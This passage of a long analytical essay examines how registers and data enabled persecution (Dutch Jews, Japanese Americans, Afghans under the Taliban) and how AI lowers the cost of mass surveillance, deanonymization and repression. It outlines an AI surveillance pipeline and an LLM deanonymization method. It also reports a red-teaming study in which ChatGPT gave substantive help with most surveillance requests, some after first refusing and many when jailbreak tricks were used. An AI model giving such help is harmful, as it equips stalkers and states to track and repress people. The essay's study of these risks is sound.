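| None | Under 10% (Denmark) | 90–100% (the three other areas) |

If registration increased the death toll, the shares should fall from the top of the table to the bottom. Instead, a straight line fitted to the 21 areas rises by 10.6 percentage points with each step towards no registration. This doesn't show that registers saved lives, because if registration made no difference, chance would still produce a slope at least that steep about one time in five (p = 0.196).

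The comparison is strong evidence against the first hypothesis, because the killers often found their victims without a register. In Ukraine, Belarus and the Baltic states, German units shot most of their victims in or near the places where they lived, and local police and residents pointed out who was Jewish. In Kavala, where the Bulgarian occupiers did register Jews, a survivor called the registration superfluous because everyone knew who the Jews were.

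It is much weaker evidence against the second hypothesis. The areas without registration were mostly in eastern Europe, where Jews often lived close together, antisemitism was generally stronger and the Germans killed many of their victims on the spot. These differences could easily hide an effect of registration in places where the Germans had to find people one address at a time and put them on trains.

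Denmark was the only country in north-western Europe without a register of Jews. In 1943, when the Germans wanted to deport the 8,000 Jews there, they searched for lists of names but found little, partly because the community's leaders had moved its papers into public archives. News of the planned round-up also leaked, and resistance groups took about 7,200 people by boat to Sweden, so Danish Jews might have escaped even if the Germans had held a perfect list.

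Elsewhere the Germans found substitutes for missing lists. When the Italian occupiers of Athens withdrew, they destroyed their lists of Jews. The Germans ordered the Jewish community to supply a new one. When Rabbi Elia Barzilai and other leaders refused, the Germans ordered Jews to register at the synagogue. They deported Jews from the city in March 1944. In the formerly Italian zone of France, SS men without lists seized men in the street and deported those who were circumcised. In Rome, by contrast, the SS had a stolen membership list, a government list and a map, but many Jews had heard rumours of the operation and had left or gone into hiding.

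Tammes then compared towns within the Netherlands. He read the letters between mayors and Lentz's office and found no municipality that had sabotaged or disrupted the registration, yet survival rates varied enormously between municipalities. The province of Zeeland, where officials began listing Jews in June 1940, before any decree was issued, had the highest survival rate in the country.

*The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) explains how the two researchers measured survival. They took copies of registration lists that municipalities had kept and compared them by computer with a memorial book of the dead. They counted a person as killed if the date of birth and the first two letters of the first name and surname matched, and as a survivor if they did not. They could do this for 126,619 people in 306 of the 496 municipalities with Jewish residents.

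A wrong date or misspelt name could cause a victim to be counted as a survivor, so the method overstates survival. It gives a rate of 29.6%, compared with the 27.1% that another historian had calculated for the whole country. The differences between towns are much larger than that error. In Winschoten, 12% of the 430 Jewish residents survived, while in Enschede 52% of the 1,264 did.

To explain these differences, Croes and Tammes built a statistical model of the 47 municipalities with at least 100 Jewish residents. Fewer Jews survived where more of the local police were pro-German, and more survived where more Jews had converted to Christianity, probably because converts had friends and relatives outside the Jewish community who could help.

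Croes thinks the fierce pursuit of Jews in hiding is a likely reason for the high death toll in the Netherlands. By his estimate, the German security police and their Dutch allies caught at least 12,000 people in hiding, compared with at most 8,240 in Belgium, where roughly the same number had hidden. The model's results are mixed, because survival was not lowest in the districts where the security police hunted hardest.

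Comparing registered towns cannot show how many Jews would have survived without registration. Croes argues that because every Dutch town registered its Jews in the same way, registration did not doom them and cannot explain the low national survival rate. The first conclusion is sound, but registration could still have lowered survival in every town, even though it cannot explain why survival differed between them. Suppose it had cut survival by 20 percentage points everywhere. Without it, 32% would have survived in Winschoten and 72% in Enschede, and the gap would still be 40 points.

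A better test would compare similar towns with better and worse registers, and Belgium comes closest to offering one. Antwerp took on 40 extra staff and updated its register of Jews every day, and 65% of its Jews died, compared with 37% in Brussels. One historian attributes the difference partly to Antwerp's earlier and more accurate registration. But Antwerp's police were also more willing to help round people up, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the register from that of the police.

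Belgium and France also complicate Seltzer and Anderson's comparison of death rates, because the authorities registered Jews there too. The French register was less complete outside Paris, and only married people had to give an address, but Tammes doubts that this explains why so many more Jews survived in France than in the Netherlands. Other historians stress that a civilian administration full of committed Nazis ran the Netherlands, whereas the German army governed Belgium and part of France and was less willing to help with deportations.

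The argument about refugees is even weaker. The Germans registered about 14,500 German citizens as Jews, and Croes reports that hardly anyone is known to have refused to register. Outside Amsterdam, German Jews were no more likely to survive than Dutch Jews. In Amsterdam they were more likely to survive, but perhaps because German Jews held posts on the Jewish Council, through which the occupiers passed their orders, and could help one another. These figures come from the registration lists, so they don't cover the few who never registered.

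The Dutch evidence shows how registration helped the killers, but not how many more people died because of it. Tammes writes that the high Dutch death toll seems partly due to registration, because the marked cards and current addresses made it quick to trace people. Croes accepts that registration could have made the persecution easier to carry out.

### The US census and Japanese Americans

In the United States, the same government that had collected the data changed the rules on using it. Americans had answered the 1940 census under a legal promise of confidentiality. On 27 March 1942, less than four months after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the Second War Powers Act became law. Section 1402 allowed the Secretary of Commerce, whose department included the Census Bureau, to release confidential records to other parts of the government for use in the war. President Roosevelt set out rules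 for such releases on 9 May, in Executive Order 9157. Anderson and Seltzer, in *Statistical Confidentiality and Human Rights*, an online collection of documents, list both measures among the wartime changes to established practice.

Seltzer and Anderson distinguish between *microdata*, which are records about identifiable people, and *mesodata*, which are counts for areas small enough to guide an operation on the ground. A count of the Japanese Americans on each city block contains no names, but an army can use it to work out where to go and how many people to expect. The Census Bureau gave the army such counts for the West Coast in early 1942. It did not need the new law to do so, because the promise of confidentiality covered only individual answers, not totals.

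In 1943 the Bureau also gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C., area, the two scholars reported in 2007. Washington was across the country from the areas the army had cleared, so this release is not evidence that the army used census names to fill the camps.

The army had little need for names because its removal orders applied to everyone of Japanese ancestry in a district and required each family to send someone to register at a control station. As in the Netherlands, the authorities made people identify themselves. The block counts probably sped up the planning, but the army could have carried out the removal without them.

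The case is therefore better evidence of how the law can change than of how much harm sharing the records added. The Census Bureau had everyone's name and address both before and after March 1942, but that month a single section of a long emergency statute gave it the authority to hand them over.

### The records the Taliban inherited

When the Taliban captured Kabul in August 2021, they took over a state that had spent years recording people's fingerprints, irises and faces. Western governments had funded much of this work, which was meant to help keep Taliban infiltrators out of the security forces, pay soldiers and issue identity cards.

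Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans*, published in March 2022, describes six systems:

- the national identity-card system, called e-Tazkira
- an American military database covering at least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan
- an Afghan database of criminals, soldiers and police
- the army and police payroll
- the intelligence service's payroll
- the Supreme Court's payroll

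The army and police payroll held home addresses, the names of relatives, and details of two people who had vouched for each recruit.

The clearest evidence that the Taliban tried to use such data comes from a former military commander. He told Human Rights Watch that the Taliban detained him for 12 days in November 2021, scanned his fingerprints and irises with an American-made device, and threatened to kill him if they confirmed that he had been in the military. The device found no match, and they let him go. Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear* points out that the lack of a match could mean something had prevented the data from being misused.

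Six Afghan judges believed the Taliban were using the court payroll to find them. One asked how Taliban members had known her mother's address, which she said was only in the Supreme Court's system. Others said the Taliban had arrested a judge at a passport office in Bamiyan, and members of a judges' chat group said his fingerprints had helped identify him. Both accounts are plausible, but the first is an inference and the second is hearsay.

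It is also uncertain which systems the Taliban could open. They reportedly captured some of the American military's handheld scanners. Two American service members told Human Rights Watch that each scanner could store several thousand profiles, including which US agency a person worked for. But most of the military's data was on secure remote servers, according to Biometric Update's *Greater threats identified for Afghanistan’s highly detailed biometric databases*. A former special-operations soldier told The Intercept that the Taliban lacked the equipment to use the data, but that Pakistan's intelligence service had the equipment and might help them.

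Accounts conflict on whether the Taliban obtained the army and police payroll records. A former government adviser told Human Rights Watch that ministry staff had lost access a week before Kabul fell, and that technology officers believed the United States had removed the servers. *The Independent Policy Review* (Rimmer, 2025), a study for the British government, states that all the former government's biometric records are believed to have passed to the Taliban. It does not address the adviser's account.

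The evidence is better for simpler records. In November 2021 Human Rights Watch reported that the Taliban had used employment files left by the old government to identify former security personnel, whom they then arrested and executed. Rimmer cites this finding and a widely reported incident in 2016, five years before the Taliban controlled the state, when insurgents hijacked a bus and used a fingerprint scanner to pick out soldiers.

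Some Afghans had anticipated the danger. Five of the judges told Human Rights Watch that they had not given their real profession when they applied for an identity card, in case the Taliban ever obtained the records. A deputy commander had described himself as a farmer. Most Dutch Jews in 1941, by contrast, had told the truth because they thought the authorities could find it out anyway.

### What one more list added

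In February 2022 a leak from Britain's Ministry of Defence exposed personal details of about 18,800 Afghans who had applied to move to the United Kingdom, and of members of their families. The ministry discovered the leak in August 2023. A court then issued a super-injunction, which bans reporting of both the information and the ban itself, and the government began relocating people in secret.

Paul Rimmer, a former deputy chief of Defence Intelligence, examined how much danger the leak had added. He found little evidence that the Taliban were running a campaign of retribution by 2025, and thought they cared more about people who currently threatened their rule. He also judged that they could already identify former officials from the records they had inherited, and that local people usually knew who had worked for the old government or for foreign forces. He therefore considered the leaked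 list a "piece of a puzzle" that was unlikely to change anyone's risk much. After this review, the High Court lifted the super-injunction in July 2025 (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2025).

Two of these reasons affect the argument about latent capacity differently. If the leak mattered little because the Taliban already had the old government's files, those files were the inherited danger that the argument warns about. But if it mattered little because the neighbours already knew, the files may not have added much harm either.

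Later evidence has made the low estimate of risk harder to accept. *Persons formerly affiliated with foreign forces*, from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), cites an October 2025 survey of 350 Afghans affected by the leak. Of these, 21 reported that relatives had died because of it, 28 reported that former colleagues had been killed, and 99 had received direct death threats. A joint media investigation recorded more than 110 killings of former members of the security forces between 2023 and mid-2025. These figures show that the danger was real. They don't establish that the leaked list caused it, because bereaved families can seldom know how the killers chose their victims. The agency also quotes Professor de Jong, who warns that recorded killings may understate the threat because many likely targets have left the country or gone into hiding.

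In the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Rimmer defends his review. He told MPs in April that one witness had described a deliberate campaign of revenge killings, but that he had looked for corroboration and found none, and everyone else he interviewed had told him otherwise. The committee published its own report, *Shifting heaven and earth?* (2026), in July. According to AfghanEvac, an advocacy group, the report does not settle whether the Taliban used the list to find people, and the MPs declined to treat Rimmer's review as conclusive on risk.

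The identity-card system has outlasted the government that built it. McConvey (2026) reports in *Afghanistan issues 18.3M digital IDs as returnees face documentation barriers* that Afghanistan had issued 18.3 million of the electronic cards by October 2026. Millions of Afghans returning from abroad still face obstacles to obtaining one. Many of the people the system could expose also need a card.

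### When a register matters most

A register can let officials who don't know a place identify people whom otherwise only their neighbours could point out. It probably adds most in a large city, or wherever people have moved to escape those who know them, as the judges in hiding had done, and least where everyone knows everyone and residents are willing to talk, as in Kavala or an Afghan village. Records did not give the Germans, the US Army or the Taliban a motive for persecution, and all three had other ways to find people.

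Amsterdam had about 80,000 registered Jews. Officials used the registration data to map the streets where Jews lived. The police, under a chief who collaborated with the Germans, then went out in the evenings with the addresses and took thousands of people from their homes. About 75% of the city's Jews died. The police needed the lists to work through so many addresses so quickly, but the lists would have been far less deadly if the police had refused to use them.

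## What does AI add to surveillance capacity?

In 1941 Dutch clerks processed 160,820 registration forms by hand. Mass surveillance today, which collects or analyses information on a whole population instead of on named suspects, involves far more material. For decades, agencies gathered more calls, messages and video than their staff could review. AI can now review much of this material, including records stored years ago.

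### More data than anyone could read

A secret British report warned in 2010 that MI5, the domestic security service, could collect "significantly more than it is able to exploit fully" and might miss life-saving intelligence already in its files, according to The Intercept (2016), which obtained a draft from Edward Snowden. The Intercept also reported that British authorities had not viewed 97% of the calls, messages and data that one programme collected. Another secret report, from March 2010, attributed this to a lack of staff and tools.

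Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, recalls that the NSA wanted to "collect it all" but couldn't analyse everything it had. Ball, who reported on Snowden's documents for the *Guardian*, writes that when the agency had to justify its mass collection to Congress, it could show only that it had helped to catch one $8,500 donation to the Somali group al-Shabab.

The cost of labour also limited how much information could be collected, until technology made collection cheap. In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated what US federal agents would spend to follow one car secretly for 28 days. They chose that period because of *United States v. Jones* (2012), a Supreme Court case about a GPS tracker that police had fixed to a suspect's car.

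| Method | Cost for 28 days | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars, one agent in each | $184,800 | $275 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $70,760 | $105 |
| GPS tracker | $240 | $0.36 |
| Location data from the phone company Sprint | $30 | $0.04 |

A beeper saves relatively little compared with following a suspect in five cars, because two agents must stay on duty to follow its signal. Agents only have to install and remove a GPS tracker, so the five cars cost about 770 times as much. Bankston and Soltani proposed that courts treat a new technique as violating a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs at most a tenth as much as the old one.

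Their figures leave out the cost of reviewing the data. An agent can look over a month of one suspect's journeys in an afternoon. For ten million people, review is the main expense, and that expense kept MI5's files unread. *The ethical problems of 'intelligence–AI'* (Bellaby, 2024) describes AI as an important solution to the agencies' bottleneck.

### From a recording to an answer

Suppose a security service holds ten years of phone recordings, street video, plate readings and online posts, and wants to know who is organising a rent strike. AI could help at each of these steps:

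1. **Transcribing.** Speech-recognition software turns the recordings into text, so officials can search calls that nobody ever listened to.
2. **Translating.** A language model puts the text into the officials' own language, and the service no longer needs a speaker of every language its targets use.
3. **Recognising faces.** Software turns each face in the video into a list of numbers and compares it with lists made from passport photographs. Two similar lists probably belong to the same person.
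4. **Linking records.** A model works out that a name on a call, the owner of a parked car and the author of a post are one person, even if the spellings differ.
5. **Inferring traits.** From what people write, the model estimates things they never stated, such as their income, religion or politics.
6. **Summarising a life.** The model condenses thousands of entries into a page on each person's work, friends, habits and grievances.
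7. **Answering questions.** An official types "Which of the organisers work for the city?" and receives a list of names with the supporting records.

Some of these abilities are older than today's language models. An NSA programme called SKYNET analysed the phone records of 55 million people in Afghanistan and Pakistan to identify those who might have links to terrorism. But such systems needed data in a fixed format and specialists to write the queries. A language model can work directly on letters, chats and case notes, and an official can query it in ordinary sentences.

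An error in one step also carries over into the next. If the software mistranscribes a surname in a recording, the model may link the call to the wrong person, and the summary will then state as fact that this person discussed the strike.

### The price of reading everyone's messages

A hypothetical region has 10 million people who each send 200 text messages a day. The average message is 30 tokens long. A token is the unit of text that language models process, usually a short word or part of a longer one.

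10,000,000 people × 200 messages × 30 tokens = 60 billion tokens a day

At the end of November 2026, Google Cloud charged $0.125 per million tokens to read text with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap model, if the customer could wait for the results. If 10 million people each produced 6,000 tokens of messages a day, reading every message would cost $7,500 a day. That is about $2.7 million a year, or 27 cents per person. Having the model also write a 500-token note on each person every day would add $3,750 a day.

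Reading one day's two billion messages at five seconds each would take about 2.8 million hours. That would occupy roughly 350,000 readers working eight-hour shifts with no days off, all of whom would have to be willing to do the job.

The same reading would cost $240,000 a day with a more capable model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at its December price of $4 per million tokens. An agency would probably use the cheap model to sift everything and the expensive one only for what the cheap model picked out.

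These sums cover only reading the messages. The government must first obtain them, which is difficult where end-to-end encryption prevents the phone company or app from reading them. It must also store them and pay people to act on the results. In a fictional scenario by Ball, the FBI gets around encryption by running hundreds of AI-controlled personas that befriend activists and join their private groups. Ball thinks existing models could do this.

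Google might refuse to serve such a customer, but a government could use another company's model. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that cost $0.14 per million input tokens in August 2026. At that price, the daily bill would be $8,400. Anyone can download the model for free and run it on their own computers, where DeepSeek cannot see what they do with it or cut off their access.

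### Old records, new models

A government can collect data before it has the software to analyze it. J. L. Lentz expected that tracing descent through the old Dutch records would take years. Officials today would still have to scan the paper, but software could then read the entries and match children to parents far faster than clerks could.

In 2006 Netflix released customers' film ratings, without their names, for a programming contest. Researchers soon identified some of the customers by matching the ratings with public reviews. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are models that can use tools and carry out a task in several steps, on the same problem. In the version with the sparsest data, the agents recovered 79.2% of identities, compared with 56.0% for a classical matching method.

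*AgentDoxx* (2026), a paper on identifying the people in anonymised text, cites a 2009 argument by the legal scholar Paul Ohm that a dataset can look anonymous on release and become identifiable later, as other information accumulates. Better models can also make a dataset identifiable, even when no new information appears.

A hostile future mayor could rent or download a language model in a day. So if the invented city keeps its old plate readings, refusing to buy AI software limits what its present police can do but gives residents little protection from that mayor.

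### Putting names to anonymous accounts

People who criticise their government online often rely on a pseudonym. Skilled investigators have always been able to unmask some of them by piecing together remarks about their job, home town and hobbies, but might need hours for each person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could do this work.

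The researchers began with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 users (67%), named the wrong person 25 times, and otherwise gave no answer. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so a government could try 10,000 accounts for $10,000 to $40,000.

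These users were easier to find than most because they had published their real names next to their posts and had not tried to hide. The researchers also tested the agent on 33 interviews in which scientists discussed their work with an AI interviewer. The AI company Anthropic had removed identifying details from these interviews. The agent appeared to identify nine of the scientists correctly and two wrongly, although the researchers had to judge the matches themselves.

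For larger searches, Lermen and colleagues built a four-step method. A model extracts revealing details from each account's posts. A second program turns those details into a list of numbers and finds the accounts with the most similar lists. A stronger model then compares the most likely candidates and picks one or none. Finally, the system gives each match a confidence score, and the operator discards matches that score below a chosen threshold.

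The researchers used this method to look for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the threshold set so that 99% of matches were correct, it found 45.1% of the owners, while an adapted version of the method once used on the Netflix ratings found 0.1%. Without the step in which a model compares the candidates, the researchers' method found only 4.4%.

They also split the histories of 5,000 users of Reddit, a discussion site, into an earlier and a later half with a year's gap between them. The method had to find each later half among 10,000 candidates, and it matched about a third of the pairs at the same 99% accuracy. This resembles finding a dissident who has abandoned one account and opened another, except that a real dissident might write differently on the new account.

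The method did much worse when it had little information. Given only people's opinions of films on different parts of Reddit, it matched 2.8% of people at 99% accuracy. At 90% accuracy, it matched 3.1% of people who had mentioned one film in both places, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Someone who posts rarely, and about different subjects under each name, is therefore still fairly well hidden.

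Lermen and colleagues say that the models mostly use clues a skilled investigator would also recognise. But the models cost less to use, so a police force that could once afford to identify only a few prominent anonymous critics could now try to identify every one who has posted enough. Ko and colleagues found that agents sometimes linked records to a real person without being asked to identify anyone.

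### The conversations that AI companies keep

Chatbots have created a new store of revealing text, since people ask them about illnesses, marriages, debts and politics. Companies keep these conversations to run their services, but courts and police can demand them. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) quotes a 2025 warning by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that "we could be required to produce" users' most sensitive conversations in a lawsuit.

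In May 2025 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and others. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Homeland Security investigators also used a warrant in 2025 to seek the records of a ChatGPT user they suspected of running child-abuse websites.

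None of these orders was an attempt at mass surveillance, and the warrant concerned a single suspect. But the preservation order shows how little a company's deletion policy can guarantee, since one judge suspended a policy that users had relied on.

Some people use intermediary services that pass their questions to an AI company without their names. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* tests whether the company could still identify them. By comparing the text of different conversations, the researchers linked at least one conversation to its author for 50–75% of users in a collection of programming chats, but for only about 10% of users in a general collection. They set the method to accept 10% of incorrect matches. That error rate may be acceptable for sorting a few dozen suspects, but among a million users it could produce 100,000 false matches for a single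 conversation.

### Can a chatbot help to build the system?

A government also needs people who can design a surveillance system. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) examined how far a free chatbot would help with this. Between March and May 2026, the researchers sent ChatGPT 110 requests on subjects such as planning camera networks, profiling individuals and writing monitoring software. Half were in plain language, and half used known tricks for getting round chatbot safeguards.

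ChatGPT gave substantive help with 73 of the 110 requests (66.4%). It helped with 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 that used a trick. It refused most often when the subject was disinformation or censorship, and least often when a request combined several kinds of surveillance. It helped with 11 of the 12 combined requests. A few answers opened with a refusal but then supplied much of what the user asked for.

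The percentages describe these 110 requests, which the researchers had refined by trial and error, and do not show how often ChatGPT would help with surveillance requests in general. One person judged the answers, though two AI models checked the judgments and agreed with 84.5% to 95.5% of them. Nobody built the systems to see whether they would work.

The study also didn't compare ChatGPT with an ordinary web search. Hussain accepts that much of the information is already in manuals and forums, and that a skilled surveillance engineer would probably manage without a chatbot. A chatbot is more likely to help a stalker, or a poor state with few engineers, because it could assemble the scattered information and answer follow-up questions.

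There is some evidence that people already use AI to help build surveillance tools. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts, apparently based in China, whose operators had used ChatGPT to debug a program for monitoring social media. The operators said the program was meant to find human-rights protests and pass the results to the Chinese authorities.

### Data that governments buy

The security service in the rent-strike example collected its own records, but a real one can buy many of them. Phone apps record where their users go, and companies called data brokers buy this location data and resell it, mainly to advertisers. American police generally need a warrant to demand a person's location history from a phone company, but US agencies believe they can buy similar data without one.

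On 18 March 2026, FBI director Kash Patel confirmed to Congress that the bureau buys Americans' data, including location histories, according to *US government ramps up mass surveillance with help of AI tech*. EPIC, a Washington privacy group, argues that such purchases undermine a 2015 law against bulk collection inside the United States. The think tank interface examined purchases by European intelligence agencies and found that none of the countries it studied had a coherent law covering bought data from acquisition to deletion.

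Brokers often sell location data without names, but this offers little protection. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier research in which four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of the people in a mobile-phone dataset. Someone with the data can often guess the owner's name from where the phone is at night and during working hours. AI lets an agency do this for everyone in the dataset and combine the results with posts, purchases and public records.

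Bought data also complicates the case for deleting public records. If the invented city deletes its plate readings, a hostile mayor may still be able to buy phone locations for the same nights from a broker. Deletion would still help people who leave their phones at home or block tracking, but the city's archive would add less harm than it first appears to.

### What is known about intelligence agencies

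In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use", as Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* reports. In the announcement, the Pentagon did not say which data the models will read. The effect on surveillance therefore depends largely on what data the law lets agencies collect or buy.

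American agencies also hold data gathered in bulk under Executive Order 12333, a presidential order that governs much of the intelligence work that courts don't supervise. Some of this data is about Americans, including financial records collected by the CIA. Another article in Just Security argues that language models weaken the rules meant to limit how this collection affects Americans' privacy. One likely reason is that such rules have mattered most when an analyst searched for or opened a record, while a model could draw on millions of records to produce a single answer.

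Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, focuses on Britain. The campaign group concludes that intelligence agencies appear to use AI to make sense of vast amounts of public and private data. It thinks the software can probably analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict movements and pick out targets. It also reports that British law exempts the agencies from many of the rules on AI.

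Privacy International qualifies its claims with "appear" and "probably" because it had to work from leaked documents, procurement notices and the agencies' own statements. The firmest evidence concerns funding and intentions. In 2025 the British government gave its national-security investment fund another £330 million over four years, for technologies that may include AI. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and MI6 wrote that their agencies used AI for tasks from summarising to finding key information in "a sea of data". This evidence shows that the agencies are trying to get through their backlog, but not how far they have succeeded. Privacy International also suggests that AI may matter as much to surveillance as the unencrypted internet did in the 1990s, but this is a forecast.

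Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six police and military systems, including Flock's cameras, British face-recognition vans and China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang. They found features that enable repression in democracies as well as autocracies, such as users' disregard for checks meant to keep a human in charge. They chose systems that were already controversial, so their comparison can't show how common these features are.

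### False matches at scale

Sceptics can point out that the NSA's mass collection produced few known successes, and that a model may just produce wrong answers faster. Even a small error rate produces many errors when a government watches everyone. If a model wrongly flagged one message in 1,000 in the earlier example, it would raise two million false alarms a day. Checking each for one minute would take more than 4,000 full-time staff. That is far fewer than 350,000, but the number of staff would again limit how much the government could monitor.

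The problem is worse when the people a government wants are rare. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the share of matches that are correct, which they call precision:

precision = πT ÷ [πT + πM + (1 − π)F]

Here π is the share of searched accounts that have a true match in the database. T is the share of those accounts that the method matches correctly, and M is the share that it matches to the wrong person. F is the share of accounts without a true match for which the method still names someone.

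Suppose a method for matching anonymous accounts to people in a database correctly names the owners of 50% of the accounts that have a match and gives a wrong name for another 1%. It also gives a wrong name for 1% of the accounts that have no match. If every account has a match, 98% of the names the method returns are right. Now suppose the police run a million anonymous accounts against a database that contains the owners of only 1,000 of them. The method returns 500 correct names and 10,000 wrong ones, so fewer than one name in 20 is right.

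The police could raise the threshold and accept fewer matches. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the method could find at least 9% of those matches while keeping 90% of its answers correct. This estimate is less certain than their other results, because those figures require the method to name someone wrongly for no more than about one unmatched account in a million, and the researchers tested only 5,000 unmatched accounts. Even if it made no mistakes on those 5,000, its true error rate could be high enough for almost all its answers to be wrong.

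Poor data also limits what AI can add. A plate reading shows where a car was but not who was driving, and two people may share a phone. Lermen and colleagues also cite a study in which the best language models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions, though they did well on Wikipedia text.

How much these errors protect people depends on who controls the system. A police force that must prove its case in court has to check each match, and false ones waste its time. Even so, American police have arrested an innocent man because of a mistaken face match. A government willing to detain people on suspicion can use a list even if most of the names on it are wrong. The authorities in Xinjiang have sometimes acted on uncertain results from the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, according to research that Hussain cites.

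## Does surveillance help rulers seize or keep power?

Reading everyone's messages helps a government stay in office only if its officials act on what they learn, most obviously by finding organisers early. If the security service in the rent-strike example identifies the organisers while they are six people in a kitchen, it can detain them quietly. Once 50,000 people are in the street, using force may bring out more. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020), a study of digital surveillance in China, cites research that found this pattern in Guatemala. The police there could destroy opposition groups by striking at their secret preparations, but attacks on open protests provoked more dissent.

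Surveillance also makes it harder for opponents to coordinate. Many people will join a protest only if it is large, so they need to know whether others plan to go. Asking or answering that question is risky when the police may be reading their messages. Officials who know what individuals think can also target them with rewards and punishments, such as revoking a critic's trading permit or giving a loyal neighbour a better flat.

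Rulers can also watch their own officials, who are often a greater danger to them than the public. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed about two-thirds of them and popular uprisings about a tenth.

### Better information for China's police

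In Xu's theory, people hide their hostility from a dictatorship that might punish them for it, so the government can't easily tell radicals, who would organise a protest, from moderates, who might join one. Arresting people indiscriminately damages the economy, provokes a backlash and can split the ruling elite. The government therefore spends on public services, which dissuade moderates from protesting even if they don't win over the radicals. Once surveillance can identify the radicals, arresting them is cheaper than providing services for everyone. Xu therefore predicted that better surveillance would lead to more political arrests and less spending on public goods.

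To test this, Xu used the Golden Shield Project, a police programme that China's central government approved in 2001. It began with population databases, identity tracking and internet monitoring, and later added street cameras. Counties completed their systems at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties with a working system to changes over the same period in counties without one. Where the system was complete, local governments spent more on public security and less on welfare and agriculture, and they arrested more political activists.

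Counties did not get the system in random order. If the ministry began where it expected trouble, arrests might have risen there anyway. Xu got similar results after adjusting for earlier arrests and spending and after matching similar counties, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Xu also limits the theory to stable dictatorships that can't fund themselves from oil or similar revenue. If the theory is right, surveillance also harms people who would never protest, because the government no longer needs to spend money to keep them content.

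### Does face recognition reduce unrest?

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, studied how Chinese police bought face recognition in response to unrest. They combined data on 9,267 protests, demands and threats that news media reported between 2014 and 2020 with about 28,000 contracts between security agencies and face-recognition companies. They compared unrest and purchases by prefecture, an area usually made up of a city and its surroundings. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), local police bought 0.2 standard deviations more face recognition in the next quarter.

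It is harder to tell whether the technology worked. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make face recognition look as if it caused unrest. The researchers avoided this problem by using the weather, which the police can't control. An algorithm searched 18 weather measures for combinations that predicted local unrest, such as thunder on a day when people elsewhere in China were protesting. The researchers then checked if conditions that usually favour unrest had a smaller effect on it where the police already owned more face recognition.

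The table shows how much unrest rose, in standard deviations, when the weather became one standard deviation more favourable to it.

| What the prefecture had bought | With an average amount | With one standard deviation more |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition for the police | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Face recognition and cameras for the police | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| Face recognition for other public bodies | 0.94 | 0.89 |

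Face recognition cut the effect of the weather on unrest by about a quarter, and by more than half when combined with high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest. The small difference in the last row could easily be due to chance, which suggests that the result is not just a sign of richer or better-run local governments.

The evidence for face recognition without cameras is fairly weak. In the basic analysis, the result passes only a lenient statistical test, though it is stronger when the researchers adjust for local income, population and government revenue together. The study also shows that the technology dampened surges in unrest, not that it made places calmer overall. In average weather, prefectures with more of it had almost exactly as much unrest as the others. That comparison is unreliable because the police did not buy the technology at random. Still, a ruler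 who fears a sudden uprising might be satisfied with fewer surges.

Beraja and colleagues say their findings don't mean China's stability depends mainly on AI. Their data also end in 2020, before police could use today's language models.

### What the Stasi's informers achieved

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, relied on people instead of software. Counting part-time informers, it had one collaborator for every 80 to 160 inhabitants, depending on the region.

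Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch used these regional differences in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021). The Stasi's district offices recruited informers at different rates, so the economists compared neighbouring counties on either side of a district border. After German reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted one another and public institutions less, and had lower incomes and more unemployment. This is good evidence that informers can damage the trust people need to organise. However, the study measures what happened after the regime had gone, so it can't show that the informers had kept it in power.

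Surveillance can also provoke resistance. *Does State Repression Spark Protests?* (Anselm Hager and Krzysztof Krakowski, 2022) used secret-police records from communist Poland and found that communities with more exposure to secret-police officers organised more protests but committed less sabotage. Poles knew a good deal about how the state watched them, and being watched made them angry.

### Why rulers need other people

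On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. The Stasi had been watching the city's opposition for years, and the authorities had assembled thousands of police, soldiers and militia but held them back. The government lost control of the country within weeks. Knowing who its opponents were did not help the leadership, because it could no longer count on its own side or on Soviet troops to stop them.

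Every ruler depends on people to make arrests, guard prisons, collect taxes and keep files. Any of them can refuse an order, carry it out slowly or warn the victims, and a ruler who asks for too much risks many of them doing so.

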